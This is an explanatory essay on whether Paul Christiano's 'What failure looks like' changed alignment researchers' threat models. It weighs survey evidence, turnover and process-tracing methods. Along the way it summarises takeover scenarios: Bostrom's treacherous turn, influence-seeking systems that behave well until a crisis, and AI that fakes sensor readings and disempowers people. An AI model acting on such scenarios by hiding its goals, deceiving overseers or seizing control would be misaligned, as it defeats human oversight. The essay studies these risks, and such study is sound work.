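# How far failure-story essays changed alignment researchers' threat models and research agendas

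## The essays and the beliefs they are said to have changed

AI alignment is the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people want. Many of its researchers joined because they think failure could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can study one directly, and researchers have often argued about the danger by describing how it might unfold. A failure-story essay argues for a risk by narrating the course of an AI catastrophe. The best-known example is "What failure looks like", which the researcher Paul Christiano published on 17 March 2019. People in the field often credit it with moving them away from an older picture in which one AI suddenly seizes power.

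Alignment researchers tend to state their beliefs as probabilities. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano estimated a 5% to 10% chance that AI would make most human activities much faster and then take over most jobs within ten years, and about a 50% chance that it would do so within forty.

People often state their credences about catastrophes in conditional form. They estimate how likely it is that a particular scenario was the cause, supposing that AI does cause an existential catastrophe. This probability is the scenario's conditional share, and the shares of all scenarios add up to 100%. A scenario's share can change even when its overall probability does not. For example, a researcher might give a credence of 10% to an AI catastrophe and think half of that risk comes from a sudden takeover, which makes 5% overall. If she later starts to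 worry about other disasters as well and her total rises to 20%, the share for a sudden takeover falls from half to a quarter, although she thinks it exactly as likely as before.

A threat model is an account of how AI development leads to catastrophe, and researchers use it to choose what to work on. A researcher whose threat model is an AI that passes every safety test by concealing its goals has reason to study the inner workings of AI systems, because she would learn little from good test results. A research agenda is a stated plan of what a person, group or funder will work on or pay for, such as a foundation's list of projects it wants proposals for.

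### The takeover that people remember from *Superintelligence*

The older picture comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when his book *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. The Oxford Martin School (2014) introduced the book with its comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The fate of humans could likewise come to depend on more intelligent machines.

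Bostrom's case rests on three claims, which the philosopher John Danaher set out on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to shape the future of all intelligent life on Earth. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. And more resources will usually help a system achieve its goal, so it has a reason to keep acquiring them. Those resources could include the matter in human bodies and many of the things humans need to live. The first superintelligence could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone.

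The argument depends on one system getting far ahead of everything else. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post from 2021, suggests two ways this could happen. AI systems slightly better than humans might speed up the research that produces their successors, or capability might turn out to be cheap to scale, so that $10,000 of computing buys an AI of average human intelligence and $50,000 buys one vastly beyond any human. Either would be a discontinuity, a sudden jump in AI capability, and would leave everyone else little time to react.

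Bostrom argued that safe and dangerous systems would look the same when developers tested them before release. A system whose goals its makers would reject does best by cooperating while it is weak, because cooperation gets it out of the test environment, and acting on those goals only when nobody can stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. Danaher accepted that it was conceivable but objected that if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, no evidence could ever rule out the danger, and a hostile AI that hides its intentions might already exist.

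The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, described the sudden-takeover scenario to researchers as a single AI with hostile goals that quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little of what humans value. Its three authors labelled this scenario "Superintelligence" but later thought the label was probably a mistake, because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios and this is only the one that most people remember.

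Bostrom's illustration of the treacherous turn, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is itself a failure story. Driverless cars and military robots improve over years and decades. Accidents become rarer as the machines get smarter, so the public and a growing industry conclude that smarter means safer. Reassured by that record, researchers release a general AI that has behaved well in its sandbox. Bostrom's book therefore already contained slow automation and false reassurance, both of which became central to later essays, although its disaster still comes from one system in one laboratory.

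### "What failure looks like"

Christiano was working on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *What failure looks like* (2019). He began with the sudden-takeover scenario, which he called the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, and said that failure would probably not look like that. He instead told a two-part story, noting that none of its concerns was novel. Both parts assume that AI is already widely used and that developers have failed at intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what people want it to do.

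Part I, the measurement scenario, starts from a limit of machine learning. The method tries many things and does more of what works, so it needs some way to tell what works. Anyone can check whether Bob voted for Alice, but trial and error cannot settle whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected that wherever institutions used AI, it would widen this gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. For example, reported crime is easier to count than actual crime, and a system told to lower the count can do so by preventing crimes or by making sure nobody hears of them. In Christiano's story, law enforcement drives down complaints by suppressing them and coercing citizens, and ends up hiding its own failures, while corporate profits come increasingly from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

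In Christiano's story, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Then the system grows too complex for humans to correct, and AI systems that pursue something measurable take over the correcting too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano imagined no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time and well-informed observers can honestly disagree about whether life is improving. Humans may well survive, but they gradually lose their say over where society is heading, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper."

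Tobias Baumann, a commenter under *What failure looks like*, asked why AI would make this worse, given that human organisations have always pursued whatever is easy to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and agreed that AI would not necessarily be better at easily measured goals than at others. The measurement scenario thus rests partly on a prediction about the kind of AI people will build. Methods that worked equally well for goals nobody can measure would remove much of the problem.

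Part II, the influence-seeking scenario, concerns systems that pursue something other than the goal their designers trained them on. Training searches through an enormous number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he worried because a wide variety of goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training proceeds by small modifications, because a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have it.

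In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang", influence-seeking systems spread through the economy. They behave well at first because being useful earns them more influence. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting. Society comes to depend on these systems so much that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a shock, perhaps a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, causes a few automated systems to go wrong, which worsens the disturbance and causes more to go wrong. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate, and humans permanently lose control. Christiano also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders one day issue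 an order and find it ignored.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo doubted the last step. He wrote that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have an incentive to police each other. He compared the scenario to all the world's leaders launching coups at the same moment, which is possible but not therefore likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without much coordination. Ngo thought the key issue was whether enough influence-seeking systems could act together while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

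### What Christiano kept and what he dropped

In both parts of Christiano's essay, AI systems with the wrong goals end up in control and humans cannot take it back, as in Bostrom's scenario. Zack Davis, reviewing the essay on LessWrong, recognised Part II as the treacherous turn carried out "piecemeal across Society" by different systems. Some readers missed this. Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's phrasing led people to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence". He conceded that Part I was misleading too, since an outright takeover would follow it, perhaps within about a year.

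In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano moved away from the older picture of a single AI system whose abilities jump suddenly. He described power passing to many systems spread across companies, police forces and armies, with abilities that grow in full view of the people who use them. He did not rule out the older picture, though. He wrote that with fast enough progress, his expectations would start to look more like it, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab.

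Even "gradual" progress was fast by ordinary standards. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom described the original takeover scenarios, would see a good chance of it taking only a month. A researcher could therefore switch from one scenario to the other just by revising her estimate of the speed of progress, without changing her mind about whether misaligned AI is dangerous.

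### Later stories

On 31 March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main story, competing companies hand their management to AI because those that hold back fall behind. The automated firms form a "production web" that trades within itself and eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Critch retold the story with the steps in a different order to argue that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome regardless of who takes each step. He concluded that researchers worried about extinction should study such processes among many interacting agents.

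A week later Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems work to make the world look good to the people who check on them. After each deception, people add more cameras and audits, until machines run the checks too and no human can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons. The systems then take control of the sensors, make them show good news, and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. Christiano called it the latest in a series of "gradually-improving stories" and said that a broader community had shaped it.

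Failure-story essays returned in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and several co-authors, argued that humans could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any takeover. Kulveit had commented on Christiano's essay six years earlier. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story with specific dates in which AI automates AI research. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI wipes out humanity within a few years.

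### The claim

Readers soon began to treat the 2019 essay as a replacement for the older scenarios of FOOM, the field's slang for an AI's sudden runaway growth in capability. A LessWrong user called niplav, reviewing the essay for the site's retrospective on that year's posts, had seen people refer to it in several places, mostly as "a newer, better alternative to the existing FOOM-type failure scenarios". According to Astral Codex Ten in 2021, some people still worried about the superintelligence scenario, but concerns "have diversified a lot over the past few years".

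When the essay appeared, Wei Dai warned that a vivid story about one AI risk could get stuck in readers' minds until they took it for the main risk or the only one. If this happened, it did not happen to everyone. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) still described the conventional discussion as focused on abrupt, decisive events and neglecting catastrophes that build up through many smaller disruptions.

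A popular essay and a change of opinion in the same years are not enough to establish that one caused the other. Yet people often claim that Christiano and those who followed him changed what alignment researchers fear and what they work on by telling stories of how things go wrong.

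## What would show that an essay changed minds

The claim that Christiano changed what alignment researchers fear is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which researchers, which fears or which years. A testable version might be that the average conditional share alignment researchers gave to the sudden-takeover scenario fell between 2018 and 2021, and that it would have fallen much less, or much later, if Christiano had never published "What failure looks like". Surveys can show whether the average fell. But nobody can observe those years without the essay, so the rest of the claim depends on weighing rival explanations.

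### Four things an essay can change

An essay can change its readers' credences, the catastrophe scenarios that come to mind, the vocabulary they share, or the projects they work on. Each of these can change without the others, though people tend not to distinguish them when they call an essay influential.

Wei Dai's comments under *What failure looks like* show how a reader can add a new scenario without giving up an older one. Dai discussed Christiano's story at length and still thought the older picture "quite plausible", for example if a large stock of computing hardware was already in place when someone found the last piece needed for general AI. A reader like this would probably include Christiano's scenarios in a list of ways AI could go wrong, but might give a sudden takeover the same probability as before.

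People can pick up an essay's vocabulary without sharing the belief behind it. The Vox article that Carl Shulman complained about took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that the word probably gave readers the wrong idea, but he still preferred it to "power", which he thought was more likely to start a debate about what power is. So a writer who uses Christiano's terms may have adopted his view, misunderstood it, or found the terms handy.

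A researcher can also change what she works on without changing her credences. She may still think a sudden takeover is the most likely disaster but switch to studying the measurement scenario because hardly anyone else does. A change in credences may also leave her work as it was. Christiano thought the basic problems were much alike whether they arose inside one lab or across the whole economy, so a reader who came to accept his picture could have continued the same experiments.

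*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) similarly reported, from survey experiments on politics, that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions were consistent to begin with. This held in samples of both the general public and political elites. Alignment researchers may reason more consistently about their own subject than most people do about politics, but that would need evidence.

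### Four explanations of a shift

Suppose the average share that researchers gave to a sudden takeover did fall after March 2019. The essay may have caused this by convincing researchers to lower their estimates, when most of them would not have done so otherwise. Or Christiano may have put into words doubts that his readers already had or were about to have. His remark that none of his concerns was novel fits either explanation, since an old idea can still be new to most of the people who read it.

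A common cause is harder to rule out, because it can make an idea look influential when it is not. In *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) gives the example of Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union became much more cooperative towards the West. One explanation is the "new thinking" about security that Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies brought with them. But a Western arms build-up and economic weakness at home also gave Soviet leaders strategic reasons to reduce hostility. The same pressures probably made the new ideas more credible and helped the people who held them to rise. Progress in deep learning could have affected alignment researchers in the same way. If AI improved gradually and in public, researchers had a reason to doubt a sudden jump, and Christiano had a reason to write a story without one.

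The last explanation is turnover, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Glenn Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, points out that people usually attribute changes in public opinion to individuals changing their views, and forget that the people who make up the public also change. Stephen Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, similarly distinguishes "active updating", in which individuals respond to the spirit of the times, from "settled dispositions", in which public views change only as one generation replaces another. How much each contributes seems to depend on the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and found that replacement accounted for more of the change on sensitive issues than on others.

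A fast-growing field does not have to wait for a generation to die. Take an illustrative field of 60 researchers who all give a sudden takeover a conditional share of 50%. Over a few years 90 newcomers arrive, and each of them gives it 20%. The new average is

(60 × 50% + 90 × 20%) ÷ 150 = 32%.

The average has dropped by 18 points without anyone changing their mind, though someone who saw only the two averages might reasonably conclude that the field had been persuaded. Firebaugh's remedy is to use repeated surveys to separate changes in individuals' views from changes in who is in the group. Even a single survey helps if it asks people how their views have changed since they joined. In Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's August 2020 survey of researchers, published in 2021, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario, which is some evidence that turnover was not the only cause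 of the change.

Turnover does not rule out the essay's influence either, because the newcomers must have got their 20% from somewhere. Many posts link to *What failure looks like*, including the announcement of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, an introductory course in the field. If newcomers read the essay before they had formed any view, it could have shaped the field's average without changing a single established opinion. It could also have drawn in people who would have found the older picture too far-fetched to work on. Both effects would show up in a survey as turnover, and distinguishing them from turnover with some other source would require asking newcomers what they read and when.

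The four explanations lead to different expectations about the evidence:

| Explanation | Timing | Surveys | Citations | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay caused the shift | Views move after 17 March 2019, soonest among readers | The same people change their answers, and readers change more than non-readers | Authors cite the essay as the reason for a new view or project | Researchers name the essay, and notes from the time agree |
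| The essay articulated the shift | Views are already moving before March 2019 and keep about the same pace | The same people change, readers about as much as non-readers | Authors cite the essay often, mostly as a label for a view they already held | Researchers say it expressed what they already thought |
| A common cause produced both | Views move after the outside development | People who followed the development change, whether or not they read the essay | Authors cite the technical results, with or without the essay | Researchers name the development |
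| Turnover | The average moves as people join and leave | Long-standing members keep their answers, and newcomers give different ones | Newcomers account for most of the citations | Long-standing members report no change |

More than one row can be true at once. Common cause and articulation fit together especially well, because progress in deep learning may be why readers were already changing their minds when Christiano wrote. Only common cause fits readers who in March 2019 had not yet begun to doubt the sudden-takeover scenario and who changed their minds later because of what they saw AI do.

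### Process tracing

Nobody can compare alignment research with a version of the field in which Christiano wrote no failure stories. Historians and political scientists often face this problem, and one method they use is process tracing. The investigator takes a single case and works out what each rival explanation implies about who learned what, when, and from whom. Then she checks these implications against the evidence.

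The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the explanation were true and how likely it would be if the explanation were false. Process tracers use these two likelihoods to sort evidence into four tests.

- A hoop test is one that a true explanation should almost always pass. Failing it does great damage to the explanation, but passing it proves little. If the essay changed a researcher's mind, she must have met its argument before her mind changed.
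- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it is strong support, and not finding it does little harm. An email from April 2019 in which a researcher drops a project and gives the essay as the reason would qualify.
- A straw in the wind tips the balance slightly. A friendly comment under the essay is one.
- A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and sinks its rivals together. Such tests are rare.

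James Mahoney, who writes on the logic of the method, notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests weaken into straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them. The hoop test above has this kind of weakness. Christiano talked to colleagues as well as writing for them, so a researcher who changed her mind in 2018 may have heard the argument from him in person. Her case is evidence against the essay's influence on her, but not against Christiano's.

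Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, adapts these tests to determine whether an idea changed a political decision. Two of his hoop tests are that the idea should have a source that existed before the decision and that it should have been available to the people who decided. An older source therefore helps the case that an idea mattered, but when the claim is about one essay, it also offers a rival explanation, since readers may have taken the idea from the older source.

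In Jacobs's account, the test that comes nearest to being doubly decisive compares people within the same case who had different exposure to an idea. His example is Andrew Bennett's study of Soviet and Russian military interventions. The army as an organisation stood to gain from intervening abroad, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest opponents within the military of the later war in Chechnya. The army's interest alone would not explain that split, but the veterans' experience would. An equivalent test here would compare researchers who read Christiano's essay early with colleagues who had the same technical news but had not read it. But people choose what they read, and researchers who already doubted the sudden-takeover story may have been quicker to open an essay that began by rejecting it.

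The absence of any mention of an idea can also be evidence, if the records are good. The German officials who designed the world's first public pension scheme, in 1889, thought of it as insurance. Jacobs found no mention in the records of their closed meetings of the danger that a later government would raid the fund, although political misuse had wiped it out within 30 years. This suggests the officials overlooked the danger, because the records are fairly complete and the scheme's opponents had every reason to raise it. Likewise, a research plan that doesn't mention Christiano's essay is evidence against the essay's influence only if the plan's author would normally have mentioned such things.

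Jacobs finds the parts of a decision that require sacrifice especially informative about motives. Alastair Iain Johnston, studying China's apparently friendlier attitude to arms control, found that its leaders mostly accepted agreements that required little sacrifice from their military and rejected binding ones. That pattern suggested a concern for China's image more than a new belief about security. A research group gives up little by mentioning a well-known essay in an introduction, but a lot by abandoning a year's work to start a project that makes sense only under the essay's threat model. Citations therefore vary in strength as evidence that an essay changed minds, and most are weak.

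### Asking people what changed them

Asking people whether an essay changed their minds works worse than one might expect. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how an event changed their attitude often report the attitude itself. Barari et al. (2025) describe this pattern in answers about Donald Trump's indictments. Respondents who said the indictments made them more supportive may have meant that they supported him despite the indictments. Similarly, a researcher who has always thought a sudden takeover unlikely might tell an interviewer that Christiano's essay lowered her estimate of its likelihood, when she means that she agrees with the essay.

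Graham and Coppock's alternative is to ask people what they think now and what they would think if they had never heard the information. Asking people directly how their views changed gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often, a finding that held after the corrections in *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*. The counterfactual question is still hard to answer for someone who read an essay years ago and has since discussed it with dozens of colleagues. A dated note from the time avoids most of this problem, as long as its author had no reason to flatter Christiano.

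### Putting numbers on the evidence

Process tracers have begun to state the strength of evidence as a number, and *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives step-by-step guidelines for doing so. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, the probability of finding a piece of evidence if one explanation is true divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

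A citation is weak evidence that an essay changed a researcher's mind if researchers who already agreed with the essay cite it almost as often. In an illustrative group of 100 researchers whose views shifted, the essay caused the shift for 50 and only articulated it for the other 50. If nearly everyone who writes about threat models cites the essay, the citation rates might be 90% in the first group and 80% in the second, which gives 45 and 40 citing researchers. A citation then raises the probability that the essay caused the shift from 50% to 45 in 85, or 53%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, about 1.1, and a ratio of 1 would mean that a citation provided no evidence.

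Now suppose that the researcher left a dated record naming the essay as the reason she changed her mind. Few people write such things down, so the probability of a record might be 0.2 if the essay caused the change and 0.02 if it did not. Of the 100 researchers, ten whom the essay persuaded and one who changed her mind for another reason would have left a record. The probability that the essay caused the change therefore rises from 50% to 10 in 11, or 91%. The record is far stronger evidence than a citation, which is likely either way, because the record is ten times as likely if the essay caused the change as if it did not.

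The lack of any citation lowers the probability more than the lack of a dated record does. With the same inputs, the probability falls to 33% without any citation and to 45% without a dated record. The citation is therefore like a weak hoop test, and the record is like a smoking gun.

Two of these assumptions matter a great deal. The first is the figure of 0.02 behind the 91%, a guess about how often people credit an essay that did not change their minds. If generous colleagues did so 10% of the time, the same record would raise the probability to only 67%. The second is that each piece of evidence is new information. Ten independent citations would together raise an even chance to about 76%, but authors copy references from each other, and once an essay becomes the standard one to cite, the tenth citation adds almost nothing to the first.

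## What researchers were already saying before March 2019

A simple way to check the credit people give to "What failure looks like" is to look at the dates of earlier writing. Christiano wrote that none of its concerns was novel, but he did little to help readers trace them. The reviewer niplav couldn't tell whether Christiano was summarising published work or ideas that people in his circle already took for granted. The difference matters because anyone can look up when a text appeared, but ideas shared between colleagues may have changed minds years before outsiders could read about them.

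### Where the parts of the story came from

The measurement scenario is close to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. The commenter niplav thought *What failure looks like* should have linked to the law or explained how the scenario differs. Another commenter, Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether Christiano was describing the future. Mowshowitz thought society had long been losing the ability to pursue anything it couldn't measure quickly, and that existing machine learning systems were already making this much worse.

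Christiano had also already published the idea that humans permanently lose their say, which Goodhart's law doesn't imply. *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, published on 23 August 2014, less than two months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, predicted that economic growth would probably become at least ten times faster, that human wages would fall very low, and that human values would not be the only ones shaping the future. Part I of the 2019 essay ends similarly, with our current values as "just one of many forces in the world". In May 2014, Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* had argued that whoever holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may shape the world for a very long time, unlike the rich of a thousand years ago.

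Zack Davis traced Part I further back, to a 2013 post by Christiano called "Why Might the Future Be Good?", and called the essay that post's "dark mirror". In both, the whole economy takes off, and the question is how far it continues to serve human values. Davis summarised Christiano's 2013 answer as "Mostly" and his 2019 answer as "Not".

The influence-seeking scenario draws on an older, more technical idea, "optimization daemons", which Christiano mentioned in a parenthesis. The idea is that a powerful enough search can produce something with its own goal, which may differ from the goal of the search. Natural selection, for instance, favoured whatever spread its genes, and produced humans, who often want other things. John Maxwell, an alignment researcher, at first took Christiano to mean that a designer would give a system a goal and the system would work out that influence helps to achieve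 it. Christiano replied that he worried more about influence-seeking that arises inside a system because training selects for it. Maxwell answered that this sounded like "a new framing of the 'daemon' idea". Wei Dai had the same impression and suggested saying so in the post, so that readers could connect the new concept with the one they knew.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on the essay that Part II also resembles Bostrom's story. Another commenter, avturchin, had written that earlier catastrophe stories featured "hyper-rational" machines, while real machine learning systems fail at random or by slowly gaming a measure. Kokotajlo replied that this was a straw man of the classic stories. He matched Bostrom's covert preparation to systems gaming their tests, the treacherous turn to the point where they stop cooperating, and the takeover to the ignored military order.

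A well-read researcher in March 2019 could already have encountered nearly every part of the essay. The remaining part was its gradual setting, and people had been arguing publicly for years about whether to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Doubts about a sudden jump

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about FOOM in 2008. Hanson thought, and still thinks, that progress in AI will come from many separate tools and will therefore be gradual, like progress in most other fields. He raised this objection before Christiano did, but it seems to have persuaded few people in the field for most of a decade.

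AI Impacts, a research project to which Katja Grace contributed, then looked for evidence in the history of technology. Its contributors worked on the question from at least 2015 to 2019, according to the project's *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). They measured a jump as the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress. Jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress were rare, and the researchers had verified only around five of them.

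On 23 February 2018, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of reasons to think that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's), unlike most technologies, would arrive through a sudden jump in progress. One reason is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could quickly become millions. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer overnight, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so there is no jump in progress. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it can't produce one.

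Another reason given for expecting sudden progress is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The reviewers answered that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world, but said a good quantitative model of this loop could change their minds. They found none of the arguments convincing but still called the question open. The page was revised until 2020, but Grace had already written in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), posted the day after the page first appeared, that she found none of the arguments she had collected very compelling.

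Christiano (2018) published *Takeoff speeds* on the same day as Grace's post. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Christiano proposed calling it slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the short version he posted for discussion, gives his basic argument for slow takeoff. A worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact, so the world would change enormously before anyone built AGI itself. He thought this pattern fitted the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

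Christiano expected a world where "everything is already going crazy" before AGI arrives, rather than one that looks like 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. He thought the best argument against his view was that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a short stretch of evolution. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science, so their failure at it is weak evidence of how useful a slightly sub-human AI would be when its developers are trying hard to make it useful. "What failure looks like", published thirteen months after he argued for this view, is set in the world he expected.

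Neither writer thought the field agreed with them yet. Christiano wrote that lots of people in AI safety held strongly opposing views. Grace thought that many of those who had considered the question gave a sudden, local takeoff at least a substantial probability, and was disappointed that the debate had so seldom changed anyone's mind. Both were arguing a case and had some reason to overstate the opposition, but their remarks have known dates and agree with each other, so the shift was probably not complete by early 2018.

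Over the following year the doubts spread beyond these two. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 conference talk in London, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for "measured skepticism" about the arguments for AI risk. A researcher who liked the talk wrote *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* and thought its most important point was that nobody qualified was seriously trying to refute the arguments. In January 2019 the same institute published Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single agent.

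In January 2019, Richard Ngo came home from a conference on beneficial AGI struck by how much people's reasons for working on safety varied. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), published on 21 January, listed at least six reasons that he had previously taken for facets of a single idea. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others. Ngo also asked for more descriptions of how AI systems would be deployed and of the threat models that go with them. Christiano's essay, which is such a description, appeared eight weeks later.

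In the discussion under his post, Ngo listed several changes over the previous decade, including that a larger share of safety researchers seemed to expect a slow takeoff. He suggested three possible reasons. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments and then disagreed with them, some of the original proponents might have changed their minds, or readers might have misunderstood the proponents all along, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo described himself as a newcomer with a limited perspective and had no strong view about which reason mattered most, but he would have been surprised if any one of them explained every change. He later decided that several of his six arguments were aspects of one core argument, so the field may have been less scattered than he first thought.

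### The shift as others described it

On 25 May 2019, about ten weeks after Christiano's essay, Tom Adamczewski named the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, based on work he had done at the Future of Humanity Institute. He identified three features of Bostrom's argument: a focus on alignment, the assumption of a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. One system's lead depends on the discontinuity, and the treacherous turn depends on it just as much, because without it people would see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, and could learn from the attempts.

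Adamczewski wrote that arguments without some of these features had "recently become prominent". He credited Christiano and Grace with keeping the focus on alignment while dropping the discontinuity. Others, he found, now worried about things unrelated to alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. He added that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. In a summary prepared for his *Alignment Newsletter*, the researcher Rohin Shah gave two examples of the argument without a discontinuity, "More realistic tales of doom" (an earlier title of Christiano's essay) and "Three impacts of machine intelligence" from 2014. For Shah, at least, the essay belonged to a line of argument almost five years old.

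Some readers doubted that the change was as large as it looked. One commenter on Adamczewski's paper had the impression that many people who worried about a discontinuity had always thought it less than 50% likely, and had prepared for it because the stakes were so high. These people would have needed to change their views less. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later post, distinguishes sudden jumps from continuous but very fast progress. Even Christiano expected fast change, so he and his opponents disagreed mainly about how much would happen before AI reached human level.

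AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Hanson and another safety researcher, Adam Gleave, in 2019. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that all four found discontinuities relatively unlikely. Hanson thought that many researchers were distancing themselves from FOOM and now described the danger as a principal-agent problem, the kind that arises when someone hires an agent who knows more than they do. The interviews are limited evidence of a general shift because AI Impacts was talking to researchers who were optimistic about safety, Hanson had held his view for over a decade, and Christiano had written the essay in question. The interview with Shah, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), took place on 6 August, almost five months after the essay, so it can't show what he thought before it.

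Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at very roughly 10% if longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, did nothing more about it. He put it at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous, though with far less confidence. If both figures hold, he can't have thought a discontinuity more than about 14% likely, since 14% × 70% is about 10%. If he thought it 7% likely, discontinuous takeoff would contribute 7% × 70%, or about 5 points, which is half of his total risk. A researcher can therefore think a sudden jump improbable and still attribute a large share of the total risk to it. Evidence that people had stopped expecting discontinuities before March 2019 doesn't show that this share had fallen equally far.

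In a 2020 online question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted over the previous three years, with lower credences in discontinuous progress and more varied worries about AI. He thought Christiano's 2018 post had been quite influential, and did not mention the 2019 essay in that context.

Someone who appears to have been a colleague replied that the change came earlier. The colleague remembered that by mid-2016 Christiano's approach already stood alongside that of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that neither was particularly dominant. In summer 2017 there was already "a lot of talk", including among staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Most people the colleague could think of had kept roughly the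 same views since then, and the visible change came from younger researchers joining. These are memories from three years later, and Shah wrote that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. But the two accounts differ mainly over whether views were still moving after 2017, and both date the start of the shift to before 2019.

### Deep learning as a common cause

Gleave's interview contains the clearest link between deep learning and doubts about a sudden jump. He saw little reason to expect a discontinuity because AI seemed to be progressing through more computation rather than fundamental insights. Computation costs money and grows in steps that outsiders can follow, so capabilities that depend on it are less likely to take everyone by surprise. avturchin's comment also fits this explanation. avturchin reported having the thought about how machine learning systems really fail just before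 reading Christiano's essay.

Deep learning alone doesn't easily explain why people changed their minds only in 2017 or 2018. Garfinkel noted that machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and that most arguments for continuous progress needed no new evidence. He thought someone could have written Christiano's 2018 post in the mid-2000s.

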